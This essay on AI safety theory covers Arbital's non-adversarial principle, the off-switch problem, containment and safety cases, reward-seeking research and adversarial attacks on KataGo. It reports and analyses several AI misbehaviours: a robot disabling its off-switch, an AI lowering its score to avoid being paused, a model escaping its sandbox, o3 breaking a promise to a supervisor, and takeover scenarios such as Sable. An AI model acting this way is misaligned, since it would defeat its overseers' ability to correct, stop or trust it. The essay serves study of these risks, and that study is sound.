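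In the design Yudkowsky prefers, the AI detects the gain and pauses until a programmer has approved its use. It no longer matters whether the gain took a month or a second, because the AI doesn't use it before then. Yudkowsky accepts that designers may never be able to make an AI use unlimited power safely, but he thinks an AI should be able to detect that something strange has happened, save its current state and stop.

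This design also makes assumptions, including about what counts as a gain. Suppose the AI pauses whenever its score on some measure of ability rises by 5% in a day. Twenty daily rises of 4.9% would make the score 2.6 times as high without causing a pause. The designers could fix this by comparing each score with the last one a programmer approved, but the measure might still miss a new kind of ability. And if the AI's goal gives it a reason to keep working, it also has a reason to keep its score low to avoid being paused.

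### First and second lines of defence

The non-adversarial principle is meant to prevent this kind of conflict. Arbital states it as "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI whose abilities are about as broad as a person's. Arbital also gives a more concrete version, that nobody should build a computation that tries to hurt its makers and then try to stop it.

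The argument is that everything an AI does follows from what its designers did. Even if it rewrites its own code, the new code results from the old. So if an AI is searching for a way to escape, its designers have already made a mistake, whether or not it finds one. Arbital compares such designers to someone who builds a toaster with a heating element and then adds a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

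Arbital's *Niceness is the first line of defense* says that the first line of defence is an AI that doesn't want to hurt people. Measures that would stop it from hurting people if it tried, such as cutting off its internet access, are only fallbacks. The article advises designers to begin by imagining that the fallbacks don't exist, so that they concentrate on building an AI that doesn't need them.

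Next, designers should assume that the first line of defense has failed and look for fallbacks that would prevent a complete catastrophe. Yudkowsky's example is putting the AI's computers in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. At this stage, designers may assume that the AI has realistic abilities and can't break the laws of physics, so estimates of its power become useful.

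Nuclear power stations have a concrete shell around the reactor in case the core melts, but the shell doesn't make a meltdown an acceptable part of the plan. Similarly, according to Arbital, if an AI tries to escape and fails, the AI's operators should be shocked and should find out which of their assumptions was wrong.

Fallbacks are probably less dependable against a smarter agent than against a melting reactor core. Suppose the first line of defense fails in one case in 100 and the fallback in one case in ten. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 1,000. That estimate may be roughly right for a reactor, because molten fuel doesn't look for weak points in the concrete the way an AI that wants to escape would look for them in its fallback. If the AI's search raises the fallback's failure rate to nine in ten, both will fail in nine cases in 1,000, and the fallback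 will have made little difference.

### The off-switch

According to the principle, the designers of an AI with an off-switch should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, which is harder than it sounds, and only then ask how to guard the switch.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. It scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't, and it picks the action with the highest expected score. As Arbital puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If there is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. The robot will therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it the goal of staying on.

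Each obvious change to the robot's goal gives it a reason to do something else its designers don't want.

| Change to the goal | What the robot then has reason to do |
|---|---|
| It also scores for having an off-switch | Keep the switch, but stop people from pressing it |
| It wants people to press the switch if they wish to | Stop people from wishing to |
| It wants to shut down after someone presses the switch | Build a second robot to fetch the coffee anyway |

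For example, suppose the robot scores 1 for the coffee and 1 for having a switch. Leaving people free to press the switch is now worth 1.8, and locking them out of the room is worth 2.

The designers could also give the robot points for shutting down. If a shutdown scored 2, the robot would want people to press the switch, and might pour the coffee on them to make them do it. If a shutdown scored 0.5, the robot would want them not to press it. If a shutdown scored exactly 1, the robot would gain nothing by influencing them, but it would also lose nothing if the switch broke, so it would have no reason to take care of the switch.

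To follow the principle, the designers must avoid all these incentives at once. The robot must want the switch to exist, to reflect whatever its operators decide, and to shut the robot down in an orderly way. It must not want to influence the operators' decision in either direction, or to arrange for anything else to happen after the shutdown.

Another approach is to build a robot that never thinks about the switch. But the building contains one, and a robot that looks for the best explanation of what it sees may well discover it. It might learn that robots stop moving when someone touches a red button, even if nobody has taught it what a switch is.

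Arbital calls implementing the principle a major open problem. By default, a robot that searches thoroughly enough for ways to fetch coffee will also search for ways to avoid being switched off. A robot limited to a few approved routes to the kitchen would avoid this problem, but it would be much less useful when all of them were blocked.

### Can people limit the difference in power?

An AI system may have several parts, such as one program that proposes plans and another that checks them. In the comments on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, someone asked whether such a system has to stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. This was almost certainly Paul Christiano, because another commenter calls him Paul, and Christiano took part in Arbital's discussions around that time and signed a comment on another page (Christiano, 2015).

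Christiano thought this kind of safety would be nice to have but ambitious to ask for. He didn't expect massive differences in power to arise in normal operation without being noticed by the AI systems designing new ones. He also disagreed that if a larger difference would cause a failure, people have no reason to think the real one is small enough. He thought they could sometimes say fairly precisely how small it has to be.

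Suppose tests show that the checker catches harmful plans from a proposer up to 200 rating points stronger, and the real gap is 50. Christiano could reasonably regard this as a comfortable margin. A commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or suspend itself. He also asked what would keep the system safe if the gap became very large. A third commenter thought Christiano had meant only that such a gap was unlikely.

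The two positions are closer than they look, because a system that suspends itself when the gap reaches 150 points still relies on the finding that the checker can cope with 200, which is the kind of limit Christiano had in mind. Yudkowsky's addition helps if the gap grows unexpectedly, but not if the tests were wrong and the checker can cope with only 100.

In another comment on Arbital, Yudkowsky compared making a smarter-than-human AI safe to building a space shuttle that could blow up because a single O-ring, a rubber seal, was at the wrong temperature. He thought Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor flaws add up to "automatic death", though he admitted he might be misrepresenting him.

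If a design has 100 small flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. With a safeguard that stops 99% of disasters, that chance falls to about 1%. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone can build such a safeguard. Yudkowsky allowed for the possibility, but pointed out that the safeguard must not cause a disaster either.

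Christiano's objection is strongest when people know a limit very well. Light takes more than an hour to travel from Saturn to Earth, so a signal from an AI on a spacecraft near Saturn can't arrive sooner. A plan that relied on this delay would fail the omnipotence test, even though the speed of light is one of the best-supported limits in physics. Designers rarely have such good evidence about how quickly an AI can act or how much it can work out.

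### Nobody wrote the network line by line

Yudkowsky asks designers why they would write a program that "wanted" to hurt them. The question is fair for a program like Deep Blue, whose programmers chose its search procedure. It is harder to apply to a trained network, because developers choose the data and the training method, and training then sets the parameters. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked a software project without anyone having to write an instruction telling it to.

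People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had considered this difference years earlier. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, compared the institute's approach to autopilot software, whose engineers choose a design that lets them guarantee some things about how it will behave. He thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning, a clumsy combination of parts that happens to work.

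Arbital's argument about responsibility still applies, since developers choose to train and run the network, but it doesn't show what they should do differently. A programmer who finds a harmful search in ordinary code can delete it, whereas developers who find a harmful tendency in a network can train the network further but may be unable to tell whether the tendency has gone. Mythos 5.1 behaved better in simulations, but it also suspected more often that it was being tested, so this doubt remained.

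For trained networks, the non-adversarial principle is a goal, and developers don't yet have a reliable way to check whether they have reached it. They can still follow part of it by refusing to run a network once they have good evidence that it is working against them.

### A test nobody can run

Nobody can make an AI omnipotent to see what it would do, but for some designs people can work out much of the answer on paper. Fallenstein and Soares's agent, for example, acts only on proof. Its suggester could become omniscient without causing a bad choice, as long as the agent's theory proves only truths and its designers have defined "good" correctly. But if the suggester also became omnipotent, it could alter the program that checks the proofs. The test therefore reveals an assumption that the proof leaves out, which is that the suggester cannot alter the checker.

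The method for proving that two graphs differ would also fail the test, because a prover who knew every fact would know how the checker's coin landed.

It may be unclear what the test means for a trained network. A network calculates an output from an input, and no input gives it knowledge of everything. Researchers could try smaller changes, such as giving a model more information or wider access in a simulation. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) proposes a related test of how a powerful AI treats less capable agents. Researchers could run a version of this today with a strong model and several weak ones, but good behaviour towards slightly weaker programs would be limited evidence of how an AI would treat people far less capable than itself.

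### Would people pass?

Few people would trust even a close friend with unlimited power. Countries restrain their leaders with elections, courts and fixed terms of office, which Arbital would class as fallbacks. If ordinary decent people would fail the omnipotence test, an agent can fail it and still be safe with ordinary power. For example, an excellent surgeon might become a tyrant if she were omnipotent.

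One reply is that a person who suddenly became omnipotent could pass the test by refusing to use the power until other people had agreed on what to do with it. Designers can also try to build this caution into an AI, which they can't do with a president.

A stronger reply is that people are better placed to restrain each other than to restrain a smarter agent. A president who tries to stay in office illegally faces judges, generals and voters, many of whom are just as clever and so can imagine most of what the president might try. As an agent becomes more capable than the people restraining it, its good behaviour has to depend less on them and more on its own aims.

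### Containment and safety cases at OpenAI

Other researchers plan for AI systems that may turn out to be hostile. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, urges developers in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) to take strong security measures long before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company combines containment with alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions.

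According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it thinks that alignment alone can't yet prevent harm. It relies more on alignment when employees and then the public start using the model. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before each group gets access.

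During research, this reverses Arbital's order, because it depends mainly on what Arbital calls a fallback. OpenAI has a practical reason for this, since developers can't rely on a model's aims before they have finished training and testing it. But according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), an unreleased model had already escaped its sandbox by the time OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August.

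In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on their most advanced models. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that equally rigorous arguments are hard to make for AI because new complications emerge at each level of ability.

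### Reading a safety case with the test

A reviewer can use the omnipotence test to find the weak points in such an argument, by marking each claim that depends on what the AI doesn't know or can't do. Take a very short, imaginary safety case:

- The model can't reach the internet.
- If it tried, the monitors would notice in time to stop it.
- It didn't try in any of 10,000 tests.
- It wouldn't try even if it could succeed.

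The reviewer marks the claims about internet access and monitoring, because both assume that the model's abilities are limited. The reviewer also marks the test results, because they are good evidence only if the model couldn't tell it was being tested. The reviewer doesn't mark the claim that the model wouldn't try, but the tests are the only evidence for it. So the developers need better evidence about what the model would do if it believed it could succeed.

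A mark means that if the developers are wrong about the claim, the argument has to rest on something else. The claim may still be true, since the model may have no way of reaching the internet.

A safety case with no marks also doesn't prove that an AI is safe, because the reviewer still has to predict what the AI would do with unlimited power. Suppose designers in 1930 had built an AI to find the best gas for refrigerators and told it to avoid gases that burn or poison people. With unlimited power, it might have filled the world with chlorofluorocarbons, clearly failing the test. But a reviewer in 1930 wouldn't have known about the danger to the ozone layer either, and would probably have passed the design.

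## What the concept adds to the argument that AI would defeat us

Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every person at almost every mental task, according to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025). They argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how, just as we can predict that Stockfish will beat us at chess without knowing its moves. AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* makes the same argument with the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen in place of Stockfish. It adds that people have power over chimpanzees because we are smarter, even though chimpanzees are stronger.

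The comparison works only if the conflict resembles the chess game in five ways:

1. The AI has a stable aim, which it pursues in many situations and over a long time.
2. That aim conflicts with ours.
3. The AI's competence covers the actual contest.
4. Its starting resources are sufficient.
5. The domain leaves enough room for better play to decide the result.

All five are true of Stockfish. Its programmers gave it the aim of winning, and its opponent wants to win too. The programmers built it for chess, both sides start with 16 pieces, and people play chess far from perfectly.

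Vinge's Principle doesn't supply any of these premises. It implies that we couldn't predict every move of a superintelligence, but that would also be true of one that wanted to cure our diseases. An unpredictable agent may also be unable to defeat us, just as a grandmaster with only a king left can't win, even though their moves are hard to predict.

In Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Neil Chilson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. He is right that predicting and steering are different abilities, since a weather model can predict a storm without steering anything. Stating the premises separately avoids assuming the conclusion, because each premise then needs its own evidence.

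The premises also leave open whether anyone will build a superintelligence. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport complains that Yudkowsky takes for granted that someone will. Part of Newport's case was that the best coding models struggled with anything beyond simple demonstrations, which is no longer true. In any case, someone could doubt that a superintelligence will ever exist and still think that it would defeat us if it did.

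### The demand for a plan

Sceptics often ask exactly how an AI would win. Vinge's Principle helps answer them because it gives us reason to expect that nobody will know a superintelligence's exact plan, whether or not the plan would work.

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence would defeat us. She asks believers for the exact plan it would use. She thinks they would have a 1% chance of knowing the plan if they were right, and no chance if they were wrong. When they can't give it, her estimate should fall only from 20% to 19.8%, so she can't infer from the missing plan that there is no danger.

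Asking for a rough route is more reasonable. Chinook's proof shows that no route to beating it at draughts exists, and a similar proof about the real world would settle the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a story in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. They take pains to explain that they aren't predicting this particular scenario, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*

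The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a story with many unlikely steps is very unlikely as a whole. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story tries several approaches and has backup plans, so it doesn't need every step to work.

Both points are correct. If a plan has five steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole plan has about a 3% chance. But if the AI can try 20 such plans, and the plans succeed or fail independently, there is a 47% chance that at least one will succeed. If all 20 depend on the same first step, escaping from the AI's computers, that chance falls to 36%. It falls further if one failed attempt leads people to stop the others.

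### Different aims, shared means

We might be able to forecast some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its aim, because the same means serve many aims. Money, electricity and computers would help an AI prove theorems, cure diseases or make paperclips. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and the coffee robot that disables its off-switch is an example. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* points out that any AI that aims to affect the world will need equipment to collect energy and move it to where it is useful.

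Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we know nothing about its aim and treat every ranking of the ten outcomes as equally likely, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is one of the nine, so we can predict that it will probably try to stay on.

This calculation depends on treating all rankings as equally likely, which they aren't if developers have any influence over the AI's aims. Some aims also need few resources. For example, an AI that only wants to book one flight gains almost nothing from extra electricity.

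Wanting the same resources doesn't always lead to a fight. Companies that need electricity, for example, usually buy it. AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might obey people, an AI about as powerful as we are might trade with us, and only a much more capable one might try to seize control. If so, we can learn little about a weak AI's aim from its obedience.

Marcus also pointed out that existing AI systems haven't shown malice. Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the argument requires only that AI be indifferent to us. Yudkowsky compares people to ants that die when someone builds a skyscraper where their heap is, even though the builders don't hate them.

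For this to happen to us, the AI would have to pursue its aim on a large scale and give almost no weight to people. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange aims, much as evolution produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus answers that developers can pause training, test the results and change the process, which no one could do with evolution. But this helps only if the tests reveal the AI's aims.

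### Finding out what a trained model is aiming at

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of the two it has learned.

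Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found a way to separate the two (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, about a world where the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed.

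Suppose the first copy, which believes that the grader wants single quotation marks and the leadership doesn't, uses them in 80% of its programs. The second copy, which believes the opposite, uses them in 30%. The difference of 50 percentage points measures how much more the model follows the grader than the leadership. The documents had to give the two parties opposite preferences because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it.

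The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages, while its preferences among the other parties changed much less. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

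These results show that training can produce an aim its developers didn't intend, and that researchers can learn something about that aim by changing a model's beliefs. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method compares only the parties that researchers think to include. Højmark and colleagues also warn that more capable models might recognise the false beliefs and hide their preferences.

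The method is also limited because models with different aims can use the same means. One model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, and another might seek it to avoid being changed, so that it can pursue a different aim later. Both would get the same result on the test, but they might behave very differently once nobody was grading them.

The study therefore supports the worry behind the second premise more than it supports the first premise. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations but not others, whereas an AI that planned a takeover would need a more stable aim. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent over longer tasks, which is also some evidence against a stable aim, at least in 2025 models.

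### Beating a superhuman Go program

An AI can be far better than people at something and still lose to them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. The program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could give KataGo's network any position and see the output, which helped it predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't read the network's parameters.

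The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games, so they trained a second attacker.

The new attacker led KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. For most of a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%.

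The attacker is a poor Go player, yet it beats KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the next. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program without a computer's help.

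KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. The old attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even when that version was given more search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences by training new attackers against each.

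| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones needlessly, though this worked less well when KataGo searched more. The defences made attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues found that any one known attack was easy to block, but new attacks kept working.

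These experiments show that an agent can be beaten even if its moves can't be predicted. The Go expert beat KataGo although he couldn't have matched its play in an ordinary game. The experiments also show that an agent's average strength is a poor guide to its result against an opponent who has searched for its weaknesses. It was still a good forecast that KataGo would beat a randomly chosen amateur.

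People may not be able to repeat this success against a hostile AI. The attackers needed an unchanging copy of KataGo to practise against extensively, and in a real conflict we might have no copy and no second chance. KataGo had been available for about three years before anyone is known to have exploited these weaknesses. An AI could also look for weaknesses in people, although it couldn't practise on a copy of humanity.

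Even Yudkowsky has had to revise a judgement about a program's strength. After AlphaGo won two games against Lee Sedol, he suggested that it was playing games that looked even to people but that it would eventually win. When AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky (2016) added a note to *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* saying that the way it lost had at least partly invalidated his essay.

### Playing without a queen

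The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess is a poor model for a conflict with AI. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he points out that chess players start with equal resources, so a small difference in ability can decide the game. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill remained in power because the scientists' ideas were useless without the state's resources.

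*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates how much resources matter in chess. If AlphaZero has a rating of about 3500 and losing a pawn lowers its effective rating by about 200 points, then playing without a queen might reduce that rating to about 1500. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 would then concede about one point in 300 games.

The estimate comes from ratings rather than games, and the disadvantage of starting without a pawn may not scale up to a queen this simply. Smaller handicaps don't always keep the weaker player from losing. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*.

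An AI might also acquire money and influence by working for its opponents, whereas a chess player can't earn a new queen that way. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* includes a route by which AI systems gradually gain control as they accumulate power and resources. Zvi Mowshowitz expects people will probably put AI in charge without any pressure from it. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs of roughly human ability could win through numbers and resources.

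The fourth premise therefore depends on time. Suppose AI systems control 0.1% of the world's wealth and double their holdings every year, while everyone else's grow by 3%. The AI systems would own as much as everyone else combined in a little over ten years. People would have time to notice and respond, though they might not respond if they were content with how things were going.

Kraus suggests several ways to limit an AI's resources. Companies could guard their models better, biological laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI monitors could read a model's messages and memory. Each measure blocks some of the ways an AI could gain resources, but the list of known ways may be incomplete.

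### Experiments, chaos and control

Lee's other main objection is that some systems are too complicated for any intelligence to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares say this about evolution, where "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee thinks the same is true of biology, wars and elections, so an AI would have to learn about them from experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

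Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with six years of thinking and four years of trials that nobody can speed up. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would still need just over four years, but it would finish nearly six years before a rival that thinks at normal speed.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn more from existing data, run better simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They add that it would leave wide safety margins in case it was wrong. Kraus accepts that this could save a lot of time, but he doubts it would make inventions such as microscopic self-replicating factories easy, especially for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

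In a discussion of chaotic systems such as the weather, one of Lee's readers quoted the writer Gwern, who argued that controlling such a system can be easier than predicting it (Understanding AI). Someone balancing a broom on one hand can't predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright by correcting each small movement. Gwern's example is a fusion reactor that holds hot, chaotic gas in place with fast adjustments.

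So an AI might control the outcome of an election without forecasting every event in the campaign. But it would need to see what was happening and have some way to intervene. The person with the broom can move a hand, but nobody has a comparable way to move a hurricane. Gwern's point therefore weakens Lee's objection to the fifth premise only where the fourth premise is true.

### Advice from the second-best AI

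Lee's simplest suggestion is that a person playing Stockfish could follow the advice of a second copy, which would give them an even chance of winning. He thinks rival companies will probably release similar models within months of the first superhuman AI. The first AI would then have to defeat people advised by the second-best AI.

Vinge's Principle allows for people to get help from an AI adviser. This works in chess because Stockfish tries to win for whichever side it is playing, but other AI advisers might have aims of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people wouldn't know how to keep any of these systems on their side, and that the systems might cooperate with each other and leave people out.

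Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks several equally powerful AIs would make the situation more dangerous, because their developers would have less room for error and less ability to invest in safety. Kraus thinks imperfect alignment might be enough to keep AIs from cooperating widely against people. This disagreement is again about the AIs' aims, so knowing that their moves would be hard to predict doesn't resolve it.

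### How sure the premises allow us to be

Kraus also asks what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. The story about Sable begins with an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, in a world where its developers do no real safety testing. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the hypothesis that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. By then, a British government institute was already testing Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had twice paused some of its training. That makes the lack of testing in the story look less realistic, although the tests and pauses don't show that developers would catch a model like Sable.

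Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI weak enough to test safely may behave differently from one that could kill everyone, much as a spacecraft tested on Earth may fail near Mars. Kraus answers that this assumes a sharp break between the two kinds of AI, and that if abilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer.

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a journalist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Suppose someone will certainly build a superintelligence, and each of the five premises is 80% likely given that the ones before it are true. The chance that all five are true is then about 33%. For that chance to reach 99.5%, each premise would have to be about 99.9% likely. None of the evidence from chess, Go or reinforcement learning justifies that much confidence.

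The same arithmetic applies to optimists who need several things to go well. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that all of them will, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. The philosopher William MacAskill replied that the book makes a much stronger claim than a 10% chance.

Marcus thinks that an AI victory is possible but not inevitable. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that a large chance of defeat is enough reason not to build such an AI. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz can have considerable doubt about each of the five premises, but the claim that everyone would die requires near-certainty about all of them.
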